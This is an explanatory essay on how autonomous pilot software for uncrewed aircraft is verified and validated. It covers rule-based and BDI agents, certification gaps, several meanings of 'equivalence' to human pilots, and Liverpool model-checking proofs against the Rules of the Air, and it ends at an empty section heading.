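# Validating an autonomous pilot's decision rules against accident reports and expert pilots

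## What does it mean to validate software that replaces a pilot's decisions?

An uncrewed aircraft flies with no pilot on board. *An Intelligent Agent Based Autonomous Mission Management System for UAVs* (Gunetti, 2011) dates the first ones to the 1930s, when they were radio-controlled target drones. By 2010 some large military types, such as the Global Hawk, could fly a whole pre-planned mission by themselves. People still supervised them, because the plan might need to change in flight and the aircraft could not work out a new one. Engineers have since tried to make software do this replanning too. Software that makes decisions a human pilot would otherwise make is a surrogate pilot, or "the agent" for short.

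Much of the British work on such software came out of ASTRAEA, a programme of government, industry and universities that began in 2006 and aimed to let uncrewed aircraft fly routinely in ordinary civil airspace. *Decision Architectures for Uninhabited Autonomous Air Systems* (Patchett and Sastry, 2007) describes a decision-making component for ASTRAEA that would act, together with a person at a ground station, as a "surrogate pilot controller". The component flew a simulated search and rescue mission in December 2006, but the quality of its decisions still had to be assessed. Engineers have no instrument for judging whether diverting to another airfield was right, as they do for measuring how far an autopilot strays from its altitude.

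Take one decision. An aircraft is on final approach and a vehicle stops on the runway. A pilot would normally break off the approach, climb away, and then either try again or go somewhere else. To give this job to an agent, a programmer can write it as a decision rule, which is an explicit instruction linking what the agent believes about a situation to an action or goal. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the form with a rule about buying food. The landing decision fits the same notation:

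```
Goal(land) : Belief(on_final_approach),
             Belief(landing_area_obstructed)
           <- Action(go_around),
              Goal(choose_landing_site)
```

The conditions come before the arrow and the response comes after it. If the agent has the goal of landing and holds both beliefs, it orders a go-around (a climb away from the runway) and adopts the new goal of choosing where to land. Other rules then handle that goal.

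### How a rule-based agent works

A belief in this sense is only a stored statement. A camera or radar produces a stream of numbers, and separate software turns them into an entry such as "landing area obstructed", which is either in the agent's memory or not. Fisher and colleagues point out that the agent rarely works from exact sensor readings. Another part of the system sends it a yes-or-no alert when a value crosses a threshold. This keeps the agent's choices few enough to analyse, but it moves much of the difficulty to other parts of the system. If the vision system misses the vehicle, the rule above will not trigger.

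The agent passes the go-around to an autopilot rather than moving the control surfaces itself. The autopilot handles pitch, heading and speed, and the agent steps in again only when a new situation arises, a new decision is due, or the autopilot seems to be malfunctioning. Fisher and colleagues describe the system as three layers, with the agent on top, continuous control below it and the hardware at the bottom. They propose logical proof for the agent's choices, mathematical analysis and simulation for the control layer, and real-world tests for the hardware.

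The best-known design for the top layer is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. It comes from the philosophy of practical reasoning, the study of how people decide what to do. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which is probably incomplete and may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. On the approach, the agent might desire to finish the flight safely and intend to land on this runway. The obstruction gives it a reason to drop that intention while keeping the desire.

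In Gunetti's account of the cycle, the agent uses new perceptions to revise its beliefs, then generates a set of options from those beliefs and its current intentions. A filter picks the options that become intentions, and a last function turns an intention into an action. He also notes a weakness in that designers find it hard to balance pursuing a goal with reacting to events. An agent that reconsidered after every small change in a sensor reading might never land, and one that never reconsidered would land even if a vehicle were in the way.

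A BDI agent has made at least one real decision in the air. Gunetti describes a 2004 flight in which Australian defence researchers put such an agent on board the Codarra Avatar, a small hand-launched aircraft. The agent had to choose, at a set point along its track, between two waypoints about 500 metres to either side. It estimated the wind by comparing the aircraft's heading with its actual path, worked out which waypoint it could reach sooner, and directed the autopilot there. The flight showed that an agent could command an autopilot, but the choice was a small one with a right answer that anyone could calculate.

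### Soar and Gunetti's mission manager

Gunetti built his own system on Soar (State, Operator and Result), a rule system that began in 1982 as an attempt at general machine intelligence. He states that Soar does not include the BDI model, though Soar and BDI agents both use explicit rules. A Soar rule, or production, is an if-then statement. The agent stores its picture of the situation in working memory as triples, each giving an object, an attribute and a value.

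Soar runs through a fixed cycle of five phases. In the landing decision, the input phase adds the obstruction to working memory. In the elaboration phase, all rules whose conditions match fire simultaneously. One rule might propose continuing the approach and another a go-around, while others add preferences, such as preferring the go-around. In the decision phase, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select one proposal. The application phase carries out that proposal in memory, and the output phase sends the command. If the preferences do not determine a choice, Soar declares an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it. Gunetti thinks Soar suits decisions on a timescale of about a second but not control loops of ten milliseconds or less, which is a practical reason to leave the flying to an autopilot.

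His system, the Soar-based Autonomous Mission Management System or SAMMS, divides a pilot's work among three Soar agents.

- The Planner takes up to ten objectives from an operator, along with information about weather, traffic and hazards, and produces a flight plan. The plan is an ordered list of actions such as taxi, climb, travel and land. On an ordinary PC this took no more than half a second.
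- The Mission Manager checks the plan for trouble and can change, drop or add objectives. Gunetti kept it separate because he regarded this authority as controversial. The rest of the system works without it.
- The Execution Agent runs continuously and translates each action into commands for the autopilot.

Gunetti tested SAMMS in simulation, using a mathematical model of a fixed-wing aircraft and a conventional autopilot. He could not try every combination of inputs, so he wrote seven scenarios, most with several variations, to represent what a mission might involve. He intended the runs to demonstrate that the system could generate a flight plan, carry it out and revise it when circumstances changed.

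Gunetti derives the functions of SAMMS from an account of what a pilot does when a supervisor asks for aerial photographs, from gathering weather information to diverting after a fault. He also quotes, as a long-term objective, a definition of true autonomy under which the aircraft would appear indistinguishable from a human-controlled one. Yet the thesis's abstract, chapter outline and validation plan contain no comparison with pilots. This fits his aim of controlling a vehicle, which he contrasts with the aim of TacAir-Soar, an earlier program of more than 5,200 rules that simulated fighter pilots for military exercises and was meant to behave like a human. The tests of SAMMS can therefore support the claim that it manages a mission in the tested scenarios, but they do not show whether a competent pilot would have managed it the same way.

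### Why certification does not already answer the question

Regulators approve aircraft and pilots separately. They certify an aircraft by examining its design and equipment, and they license a pilot after training and examination. Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015), in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, call the two sides "safe to fly" and "flown safely". The first covers certification requirements and guidelines for system design, and the second covers flight procedures and operations, including the rules of the air.

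Existing rules on both sides are written for a pilot who is on board, in control and responsible. This is obvious in the duty to "see and avoid" other aircraft, and less so in the certification of equipment. The central requirement there is that the worse a failure's consequences, the rarer it must be. A catastrophic failure may happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. To show that a system meets this requirement, engineers ask whether it could perform each function when it should not, fail to perform it when it should, or perform it incorrectly. Those questions have clear answers for lowering the undercarriage, but to answer them for deciding whether to continue an approach, somebody first has to say what the correct decision would have been. Aircraft certification has never required that. Patchett and colleagues observe that the analysis reveals little about decisions formerly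 made by the pilot, because nobody certifies those decisions as part of a crewed aircraft.

According to Fisher and colleagues, certification arguments usually assume that a pilot with adequate information and controls will act to keep the aircraft safe, and they rarely go further. They see an opportunity in autonomous software because an engineer can examine an agent's choices in detail, which nobody can do with a pilot's intentions. This is a real advantage, but it does not make up for everything that a licence takes for granted. An examiner sees only a sample of a candidate's decisions and trusts ordinary human sense and experience to cover the rest, but a set of rules lacks these unless someone has written them in.

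The agent therefore belongs partly to each route. It is part of the aircraft's equipment, so it comes under "safe to fly", but its job is to ensure that the aircraft is flown safely. Patchett and colleagues had little doubt that industry could build an uncrewed aircraft that was safe to fly, but they thought much more work remained on the operational side.

### Verification and validation

The difference between verification and validation matters here, though people often use the words loosely. Verification means checking that the software meets its written specification. Validation means checking that the specification, and the behaviour that results from it, are right for the real task. Patchett and colleagues give the usual short versions, "have we built it right" for verification and "have we built the right thing" for validation.

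In SAMMS, the operator gives each objective an execution priority from 1 to 5. Each hazard has a threat level, also from 1 to 5, where 1 is negligible, 4 means the hazard can damage the airframe, and 5 means it can destroy it. The agent aborts an objective if it perceives a threat in the area with a level higher than the objective's priority. It would therefore abort a priority 3 objective when a level 4 threat appears, but it never aborts a priority 5 objective under this rule, because no threat level exceeds 5.

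This rule is easy to verify. There are 25 combinations of priority and threat, the agent should abort in exactly 10 of them, and a tester can run them all. Suppose the code passes, and a civil operator then gives a survey of a town priority 5 because the client needs the pictures that day. If a storm of threat level 5 moves in, the agent carries on as specified, and the aircraft may come down on the town. The code has no fault, but the threat scale measures danger to the mission and the airframe and doesn't account for danger to people on the ground. The same rule could be sensible for a cheap drone over empty sea, so it is valid or invalid only for a particular task.

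By these definitions, most of what Gunetti's simulations can show is closer to verification, although he calls it "validation", because the simulations exercise the functions he set out to build. He identifies a problem that affects both kinds of checking, which is that a system can give the correct response for the wrong reason. An agent might pass a test by going around when a vehicle blocks the runway, but only because a faulty rule about the rate of descent fired. With the same vehicle and a gentler descent, it would land. Gunetti therefore argues that testers have to follow the decision process as well as the output. *Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* (2025), which describes a set of safeguards around an autonomous drone's decisions, makes the related argument that matching inputs to outputs cannot establish correctness, because correctness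 also depends on operational constraints and on what people expect of the drone.

### Explicit rules and learned behaviour

A decision process is much easier to follow when its rules are explicit. A neural network could also learn to break off an approach, by training on recorded landings, but its reasons would be spread across many numerical weights. Fisher and colleagues call the reasons behind such systems' actions "often quite opaque", and they prefer agents that have explicit reasons for their choices. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still favours a BDI agent because engineers can use model checking, an automated search through the program's possible states, on the code that will actually run. Engineers could also translate the properties they have checked into ordinary language, so people without training in logic can compare them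 with what the system is supposed to do.

Explicit rules can also be traced to their sources. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes Hawk, an experimental agent whose rules came from interviews with experts, discussions with instructors and training materials. If one of its rules looks odd, a controller can dispute it.

Rules and learning can overlap. Soar can store the result of solving a subgoal as a new production, which gives the agent a readable rule that no engineer wrote. *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a design for search and rescue drones that selects plans using both symbolic reasoning and neural evaluation, so reading its rules explains only part of a decision.

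Being able to read every rule does not ensure that the rules are correct. The landing rule looks sound, but it has no condition about fuel, and an aircraft with fuel for only one approach might do better to land short of the vehicle or on a parallel taxiway. A reviewer may miss that gap because readers tend to focus on what a rule contains. Other errors come from combinations of rules. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) acknowledges that rule-based agents are easy to interpret, but warns that resolving one local conflict between aircraft can create a worse one further on. A go-around can do the same if it sends the aircraft up into departing traffic. With thousands of rules, no one can work out such combinations by reading.

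Finding these errors requires a source of good decisions other than the rules themselves. Patchett and Sastry planned to use published accident and incident reports and interviews with aircrew to establish appropriate responses. They would then put the agent and human crews through the same emergencies, with the crews in a cockpit simulator, and compare their responses.

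## What would count as equivalence to a human pilot?

If the agent and the crews respond differently to one of those emergencies, the agent may be wrong, the crews may be wrong, or both may have made a reasonable choice. Nobody can tell which without first deciding what the agent should have in common with a pilot. Calling an agent "equivalent" to a pilot could mean that it obeys the same rules, makes the same decisions, passes the same competence tests, or has the same accident rate, and each of these claims needs separate evidence.

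### Four meanings of equivalence

An agent obeys the same rules as a pilot if it complies with every rule that applies to the flight. Engineers can support this claim with logical proof or tests, and a single unexcused breach refutes it. But regulators wrote the rules for people to interpret. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, note that the British Rules of the Air are about 15,000 words long and that some passages can be read in more than one way. One rule requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right when there is danger of collision. It gives no distance at which the danger begins, so turning at five miles and turning at half a mile could both count as compliance. To give the claim a definite meaning, somebody has to interpret the rules and watch for breaches of that interpretation, as an examiner does in a driving test.

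Rules also leave many of a pilot's decisions open, such as which of two suitable airfields to divert to. Sometimes the right decision breaks the rules. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2015), an emergency manoeuvre to avoid a collision may contradict the Rules of the Air or a controller's instructions.

To claim that an agent makes the same decisions as a human pilot is to claim behavioural equivalence, meaning that the agent decides as a competent pilot would in the same situation, within a stated tolerance. The comparison that Patchett and Sastry planned could test this statistically, as long as the crews and the agent had the same information and the researchers set the tolerance beforehand. For instance, they might count a match if the agent starts a go-around within three seconds of when pilots usually do, or if it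 diverts to any airfield that at least a fifth of the pilots chose. Choices outside those limits would count against the claim. Without limits, a supporter of the agent could explain away any mismatch as a difference of style.

In *Certification of a Civil UAS*, Cameron, Webster and colleagues proposed to map what a pilot does before, during and after a particular flight, build an agent to fill that role, and check whether it behaved as people expect a pilot to. The flight ran from Aberporth in Wales to Sumburgh in Shetland, mostly along controlled air corridors, with possible system failures, converging traffic and worsening weather. They judged even this too large for the time and money they had, so they narrowed the work to sensing and avoiding other aircraft. A general claim of behavioural equivalence would have to cover far more than one route, as a pilot's licence does.

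Competence tests are easier to apply, since the agent either passes or fails, but it is less clear what a pass would show. In 2015, a newcomer seeking the CAA's permission to fly small drones for work had to complete a course and have flown for two hours in the previous three months. Someone with a current licence for crewed aircraft could skip the theory. This exemption makes sense for people, because a pilot who learned about weather and airspace in a light aeroplane still knows about them when flying a drone. An agent's success on one aircraft gives no such assurance about another, since one of its rules may depend on the first aircraft's speed or turning circle.

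The last claim is that the agent has an equivalent level of safety, meaning that its operations cause harm no more often than comparable piloted operations. The direct evidence is a count of accidents over many flight hours. A rate clearly higher than that of pilots refutes the claim, but confirming the claim takes much longer. The CAA gave one fatal accident in ten million flight hours as an example of an acceptable rate for a large aeroplane. An agent with twice that rate would still have about a one in seven chance of flying ten million hours without a fatal accident.

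The result also depends on the comparison group. Sogokon and colleagues quote an American recommendation that the risk limit for uncrewed aircraft should be no stricter than the accepted fatality rates of general aviation, which covers most flying outside the airlines and the military. An agent could meet that standard and still be much more dangerous than an airline crew. Testers must also decide whether to count every accident or only those the agent caused. Sogokon and colleagues mention a similar dispute over Mobileye's rules for driverless cars, which critics say focus on not causing accidents rather than on avoiding them altogether. An agent that kept its right of way until it collided might escape blame without making anyone safer.

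### What the UK regulator meant by the word

British guidance made "equivalence" an official term, with a narrower meaning than many readers would expect. The guidance is CAP 722, the CAA's main document on uncrewed aircraft. Cameron and colleagues list three requirements that an earlier edition set for routine flight among other traffic:

- Safety: the uncrewed aircraft must be no less safe than a crewed one.
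- Equivalence: it must be able to comply with existing aviation rules.
- Transparency: it must not need special services from air traffic control in order to communicate, comply and avoid adverse effects on others.

The safety requirement therefore concerns harm, and the equivalence requirement concerns rules. Neither requires the agent to choose as a pilot would. The 2015 edition took the same approach. It required operators to show an "equivalent level of compliance" with the rules for crewed aircraft, and it said that controllers should not have to do anything different for an uncrewed one.

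The current edition of the CAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2024), dated April 2024, sets the basic policy that civil uncrewed aircraft must meet at least the same safety and operational standards as crewed aircraft on the same type of operation in the same airspace. They must be able to follow the rules that apply to crewed aircraft there and must interact with other airspace users in a "transparent" manner. All three older ideas are still present in substance. The CAA (2024) still listed this edition as current in June 2026, although new drone laws had taken effect that January and the CAA had promised in *Updates to Unmanned Aircraft Regulations* to change its policy documents to match.

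The CAA currently expects uncrewed aircraft systems to be deterministic, meaning that they always respond in the same way to the same data. This requirement conflicts with a literal version of behavioural equivalence, because different pilots can respond differently to the same situation. If 70 out of 100 pilots would go around and 30 would land, a deterministic agent has to do one or the other every time, so it can agree with most of the pilots but can't reproduce the spread of their choices.

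Researchers have used "equivalence" more broadly than the regulator. Cameron and colleagues report the CAA's definition, but they also want to demonstrate the agent's "equivalence" to a human pilot, meaning that its decisions are consistent with a pilot's. They start with the Rules of the Air. Pilots have used the word in a third sense. A working group of the Honourable Company of Air Pilots called equivalence "sacrosanct" in its *UAV Working Group Report May 2016* (2016), but explained it as the ability to detect a threat, assure separation and avoid a collision. An agent could meet that description using methods no pilot would use.

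Cameron and colleagues also write that an aircraft that has lost its link to the ground must make the same rational decisions as an onboard pilot to maintain the same level of safety. They treat agreement with pilots as the way to achieve safety, although a decision that matches a pilot's can be unsafe and a different one can be safe.

### Agreement and safety in 100 scenarios

In a hypothetical test of 100 simulated emergencies, a panel of pilots chooses safely every time. Agent A makes the same choice as the pilots in 95 emergencies and a dangerous choice in the other 5. Agent B agrees with the pilots in only 70, but its choices in the other 30 are also safe, such as diverting earlier or going around when the pilots would have landed. A tester who ranks the agents by agreement will prefer A, even though B always chose safely.

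The agreement score also depends on which scenarios the tester picks. Suppose the tester adds 900 routine situations in which both agents do what the pilots do. Agent A's agreement rises from 95% to 99.5%, and agent B's rises from 70% to 97%. Agent A is still dangerous in the same five situations. To estimate the harm, the tester needs to know how often those situations arise and what A's choices in them lead to. If one of the five comes up once in every 1,000 flights, and A's choice then leads to a crash one time in ten, its decisions will cause one crash every 10,000 flights on average.

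Agent B also deserves some suspicion, because an agent can be safe without being useful. One that never took off would be safe in all 100 scenarios. If B diverts when pilots would have landed, its operator pays for the extra fuel and another airfield has to handle unexpected traffic. A diversion can also bring risks that appear only after the simulation ends. Each of B's 30 disagreements is therefore a good reason to ask why it chose differently, but none is evidence of danger by itself.

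The example assumes that the pilots were always right. If they had chosen badly in three scenarios, an agent that always agreed with them would have made the same three bad choices.

### Which pilot sets the standard?

Anyone who compares an agent with "a pilot" needs to specify the reference pilot, meaning the human standard for the comparison. The average pilot can be a poor choice because a few bad pilots can raise the average accident rate well above that of most pilots. Suppose 90 pilots out of 100 each have one accident per million flight hours, while the other 10 fly tired or carelessly and have 11. The average is two, so an agent that matched it would have twice the accident rate of 90 of the 100 pilots.

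A licensed pilot is easier to define, but a licence shows only that its holder met a minimum standard when tested. An expert pilot sets a higher standard but is less typical of the people who fly every day. Patchett and colleagues make this objection to how manufacturers test crewed aircraft. Test pilots are highly trained and motivated, and their decisions may not represent those of a line pilot, who flies the aircraft in ordinary service, on any given day. Patchett and colleagues see an advantage for software here, because engineers can verify the same decision-maker that will later fly the aircraft.

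That advantage disappears if test pilots also supply the reference decisions. The standard would be too high, and copying their decisions could also be dangerous, since experts' decisions are safe partly because experts carry them out skillfully. A test pilot might reasonably accept a landing in a strong crosswind because of an unusual ability to handle it, but an agent that made the same decision and relied on an ordinary autopilot to fly the landing could crash.

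An unimpaired pilot is rested, sober and paying attention. Being unimpaired is a condition rather than a level of ability, so it can be combined with any of the other standards. There is little reason to leave it out, because few people would accept "a tired pilot would have done the same" as a defence of an agent's decision.

Equivalence also depends on where the reference pilot sits. The CAA warned in 2015 that remote pilots have fewer sensory cues and lack "the sense of a shared fate with the vehicle", and that this affects how they perceive risk. An agent modelled on remote pilots might therefore accept risks that a pilot on board would refuse.

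### The competent and careful driver

Road regulators have defined numerically the human driver they use as a reference. Under UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping systems, which steer and brake a car within its lane, must not cause reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. Where there is no more specific requirement, they must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. British officials adopted similar wording in *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests*, which includes the criterion that the system should avoid any collision that such a driver could avoid.

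Annex 3 of the regulation contains two models of this driver as guidance. In the simpler one, when a car cuts in from the next lane, the driver starts evaluating the risk once that car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The evaluation takes 0.4 seconds, and the driver takes another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

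These figures are enough to decide whether a crash was preventable. Suppose a slower car cuts in at a steady speed and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). The gap shrinks by 11.5 metres before the model driver starts braking, about 5.5 metres while the braking builds up, and about 4 metres at full braking. If the gap was more than 21 metres when timing began, the model driver avoids the crash, so an automated system should have avoided it too. If the gap was 15 metres, the model driver hits the other car and the crash counts as unpreventable.

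An engineer can dispute any of these figures, which is better than arguing about what a good driver would do. But the simpler model is crude because it either does nothing or brakes fully, so it never slows early when another car looks likely to cut in. A UN working party's report, posted on the vehicle regulation site GlobalAutoRegs, says a new performance model was introduced "for reference" alongside changes for higher speeds. This second model can brake gently before the situation becomes an emergency.

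Neither model closely matched real drivers. Researchers ran both through 38 near-crashes from an American study of everyday driving. In each, another car had cut in and the real driver had avoided a collision. One model generally braked later than the drivers had and crashed in three cases, while the other generally braked much earlier. A regulator can still use a model like this to set a useful minimum, but shouldn't present it as a measurement of what competent drivers do.

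Aviation could borrow the method for narrow tasks. A model pilot for avoiding a converging aircraft might have a detection distance, a decision time, and a rate of turn. A model pilot for choosing where to divert would be much harder to write, because several choices may be acceptable and reaction speed has little to do with which is best.

### Should a human set the standard at all?

One argument for a human benchmark is that the public already accepts the risks of piloted aircraft. Patchett and colleagues point out that absolute safety is generally unachievable, so aviation aims for a level of risk that society will accept. A regulator who asks an agent to be at least as safe as pilots can start from an accepted level instead of inventing one. This is a good argument for comparing accident rates but a much weaker one for copying pilots' decisions, because people on the ground have no stake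 in whether the software makes decisions the way a pilot does.

Predictability is a better reason to copy human pilots. When two aircraft meet head-on, turning right is safe because the other aircraft will also turn right. An agent that worked out that a left turn would save fuel could turn straight into the other's path. Controllers also space traffic by assuming how quickly aircraft will follow instructions, so the CAA required uncrewed aircraft to respond about as quickly as crewed ones. Under the current edition, an uncrewed aircraft's avoidance manoeuvre must not make another aircraft's collision avoidance system less effective. Testers can study these interactions directly. Cameron and colleagues built a simulation in which people in flight simulators could share the airspace with the agent, so that the test would include their reactions.

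The main argument against a human benchmark is that it can preserve human mistakes. If pilots tend to continue bad approaches because they are close to home, an agent that matches them will continue too, even though it has no such motive. A human benchmark can also leave a machine's strengths unused. In the time a pilot takes to find one suitable field after an engine failure, an agent with a good map could compare every field within gliding range.

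The agent may also see less well than a pilot, in which case it should make different decisions. Suppose a pilot can make out a vehicle on the runway from two kilometres away, but the agent's camera can do so only from 500 metres. In poor light, the pilot can safely continue an approach for longer than the agent can. If the agent continued for as long as the pilot, it would be making the same decision but would have much less time to correct it.

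The most important difference is that nobody is on board. The CAA observes that the consequences of an accident then depend purely on where it happens. Patchett and colleagues add that designers might build an uncrewed aircraft to crash safely. For example, an engine might fail with an empty field directly below and a runway just within gliding range on the far side of a village. A pilot on board might try for the runway, because landing in a rough field could kill everyone in the aircraft. For an uncrewed aircraft, the field is the better choice even if the landing destroys the aircraft, because falling short of the runway could kill people in the village.

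The case for imitating human pilots is therefore strongest when other people have to anticipate what the aircraft will do, and weaker when a decision affects only the aircraft and the ground beneath it. The Rules of the Air already contain many of the conventions that pilots and controllers use to anticipate one another, so proving compliance with those rules is a sensible first goal.

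## Can the agent be proved to obey the rules pilots must follow?

Researchers at the University of Liverpool tried to prove that an autonomous pilot obeys the rules human pilots must follow, in a series of papers between 2011 and 2014. They built a simulated uncrewed aircraft, callsign VEC123, at the university's Virtual Engineering Centre, whose partners included BAE Systems and Airbus. Cameron and colleagues narrowed this project from a pilot's whole role to sensing and avoiding other aircraft.

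Webster, Fisher and colleagues had no description of a pilot's decisions that a computer could check, so in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* they used the Rules of the Air instead. Human behaviour is very difficult to analyse in general, but pilots are supposed to follow these rules, which are written down. If every choice the agent makes conforms to them, its decisions are consistent with a pilot's at least in that respect.

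### Turning a rule into logic

The researchers started with three rules from the 2010 British regulations. Two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right if there is a danger of collision. An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise. No aircraft may taxi without permission. All three rules are fairly clear and apply to an ordinary flight. The first two can conflict, which made them a harder test. The researchers avoided rules about particular heights and distances because their first model included neither.

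They then translated each rule into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is true over time. The symbol □ means "at every moment from now on", ◇ means "now or at some later moment", and ⇒ means "implies". The head-on rule became:

```
□(objectIsApproaching ⇒ direction = Right)
```

The formula means that whenever an object is approaching head-on, the aircraft's direction is to the right. If the box came after the arrow, the formula would mean that an aircraft that meets an object head-on now must keep turning right forever.

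To translate the rules, the researchers also had to resolve the conflict between them. An aircraft that meets another head-on near an aerodrome should turn right under one rule and left under the other. They wrote an exception into the left-turn formula so that it applies only when nothing is approaching. This is sensible, but the rule as they quote it contains no such exception. Cameron and colleagues ask whether engineers in this position should verify one rule, both, neither or some alternative, a question that checking cannot answer.

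### Searching every state

In model checking, a tool tests such a formula, or property, in every state the program can reach. A state is everything the program has stored at one moment. The checker tests the property in the initial state, then moves on to the next. Where two things could happen next, it follows one branch to its end, then goes back and follows the other. If it reaches a state that breaks the property, it stops and reports the path that led there, called a counterexample. If it checks every state without finding one that breaks the property, it has proved the property for that model.

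The main obstacle to a proof is the number of possible states. Ten independent yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and thirty can combine in more than a billion. Engineers call this the state space explosion, and it's why they simplify their model of the world around the agent before checking the agent against the rules.

The first Liverpool model was very simple. The researchers wrote it in Promela, a language for describing processes that send each other messages, and checked it with a tool called SPIN. One process was the Executive, the agent that makes the decisions. The others were a sensor unit, a navigation manager and air traffic control. The model did not represent physical airspace. At arbitrary times, the sensor unit could raise or cancel an alert and the navigation manager could request a change of heading, so SPIN explored every sequence of messages the model allowed.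 The Executive satisfied all three rules, and each check took milliseconds.

### Checking an agent that has beliefs

Promela has no built-in way to represent beliefs or goals. Also, a proof about a model written separately from the flight software is worth little if the two differ. The researchers therefore rewrote the Executive in Gwendolen, a programming language for BDI agents designed for verification. A Gwendolen program is a set of plans, each with a triggering event, a condition and a list of things to do. This version of the Executive had 44 plans.

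The researchers checked the agent with Agent JPF (AJPF), which builds on a NASA tool called Java PathFinder. AJPF runs the agent program itself and examines each state it passes through, so the check doesn't rely on a separate model that might differ from the program. The researchers could also connect a Gwendolen agent to a flight simulator. However, checking was slower, taking minutes or hours for each rule.

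The formulas changed too, because they now described what the agent believed. B(exec, p) means that the Executive believes p:

```
□(B(exec, objectIsApproaching) ⇒ B(exec, direction(right)))
```

To find out whether AJPF would catch a realistic mistake, Webster and colleagues planted one. The correct program gives avoiding a collision priority over navigation. In the faulty version, an agent that received both an object alert and a request to change heading would deal with one and then the other. AJPF reported that the head-on property failed. The paper does not print the counterexample, but the faulty plan implies a sequence like this one:

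| Step | What happens | What the Executive then believes | Head-on property |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The aircraft is flying normally near an aerodrome | Normal flight, near aerodrome | Holds |
| 2 | The sensor unit reports an object ahead and the navigation manager asks for a new heading | Both messages received | Holds |
| 3 | The Executive deals with the object | Object approaching, direction right | Holds |
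| 4 | The Executive deals with the heading request, turning left because of the aerodrome rule | Object approaching, direction left | Fails |

A tester who tried each message separately would never see this fault.

The researchers then modified the agent so that it would deliberately break the head-on rule in some cases. If an approaching aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and a right turn by the agent would take both aircraft to the same side. The modified agent turned left in that case, and turned right if the other aircraft seemed to be turning right or if its intention was unknown. The original property no longer matched this behaviour, so the researchers replaced it with one property for each case, and the agent satisfied them all. They argue that the new behaviour does not really conflict with the Rules of the Air, because a human pilot would be expected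 to do much the same.

They may well be right about pilots, but the proof is not evidence for it, because they changed the program and the property together and AJPF confirmed that the two matched. If the other pilot banks left by mistake and then corrects to the right, as the rule requires, the agent's left turn would create the danger it was supposed to avoid. Someone would have to study real encounters to find out whether this happens often enough to make the new behaviour worse than the old.

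### The 23 properties

*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account of the work. By then the Executive could manage a flight from the ramp at one airport to the ramp at another. It polled seven subsystems in turn for updates on things such as fuel, position, weather and air traffic control, and a separate Planner worked out its routes.

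The researchers listed 23 properties for this agent, some from the Rules of the Air and others from airmanship, which is behaviour people expect of a competent pilot but the rules do not spell out. They derived the airmanship properties from interviews with subject matter experts and did not claim that the list was complete.

| Origin | Number | What the properties cover |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Air | 8 | Avoiding collisions (3), clearance from air traffic control (1), keeping 500 feet from people and objects (2), height over towns (1), weather at the destination (1) |
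| Airmanship | 14 | Polling each subsystem (7), checking fuel before taxi, cruise and approach (3), diverting around closed airspace (2), pursuing the mission and stopping when it is complete (2) |
| Internal check | 1 | Deleting old fuel readings |

The total slightly overstates the coverage because the three collision rules share a single formula, and the 500-foot rule and the diversion requirement each appear in two versions.

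Some of the formulas also require much less than the English they stand for. The head-on rule now looked like this:

```
□(B(exec, intruderAircraft) ⇒ ◇B(exec, flightPhase(emergencyAvoid)))
```

The formula requires that whenever the Executive believes an intruder is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it has entered its emergency avoidance phase. The formula does not mention turning right. Webster and colleagues consider it adequate because the Planner will then calculate a route to the right, but the proof only assumes that the Planner will do this. The formula also sets no deadline, so on its own it would allow the agent to react too late. They use the same formula to represent a commander's duty to take "all possible measures" to avoid a collision, on the grounds that the Executive can do nothing else, although a pilot could also climb, descend or call the controller.

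The formal versions of the airmanship rules leave out even more of what the rules mean. The duty to pay attention to air traffic control becomes a requirement that the Executive repeatedly polls the relevant subsystem, with no mention of acting on the answer. Before setting off, the agent must hold a belief about its fuel level, but it would satisfy that formula even if it believed the tanks were almost empty. Another property requires it to keep the goal of completing its mission until it believes the mission is complete. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that it might be better to let the agent give up an impossible mission. As written, the agent could pass the check by persisting with a mission that a competent pilot would certainly abandon.

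One airmanship property is that the agent must stop trying to complete its mission once the mission is complete. The researchers included this seemingly obvious property because nothing can be taken as obvious for software.

### A fault that simulated flights had missed

All 23 properties eventually passed, but some failed at first. Webster and colleagues describe in detail how one property failed, and they give the size and length of the search only for that property.

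The property required the Executive to eventually delete any belief about how much fuel it has. Otherwise, the next reading would leave it believing two fuel levels, only one of them correct, and it might approve a route it did not have the fuel to fly. AJPF ran for 5 minutes and 41 seconds, explored 28 states and found a violation. In the state where the property failed, the aircraft had landed at Sumburgh and returned to the ramp, but the agent still believed, from an old message, that it had 200 litres of fuel.

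The researchers first checked the landing plans, which deleted their fuel reading correctly. They then found that the agent received a reading at three points in the flight but deleted one at only two. The missing deletion was at the beginning, when the agent was planning to taxi. After they added it, the property held. AJPF covered 365 states in this search and took 1 hour, 58 minutes and 46 seconds, or almost 20 seconds per state, because it had to execute about 1.7 billion program instructions. A whole flight fits into so few states largely because the model leaves out most of the physical world.

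The earlier simulated flights had not exposed the fault because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel. This is probably the most persuasive result in the series because nobody had planted the error, it could have mattered in flight, and the checker found it without anyone having to think of a low-fuel scenario.

### Combining proof with flight simulation

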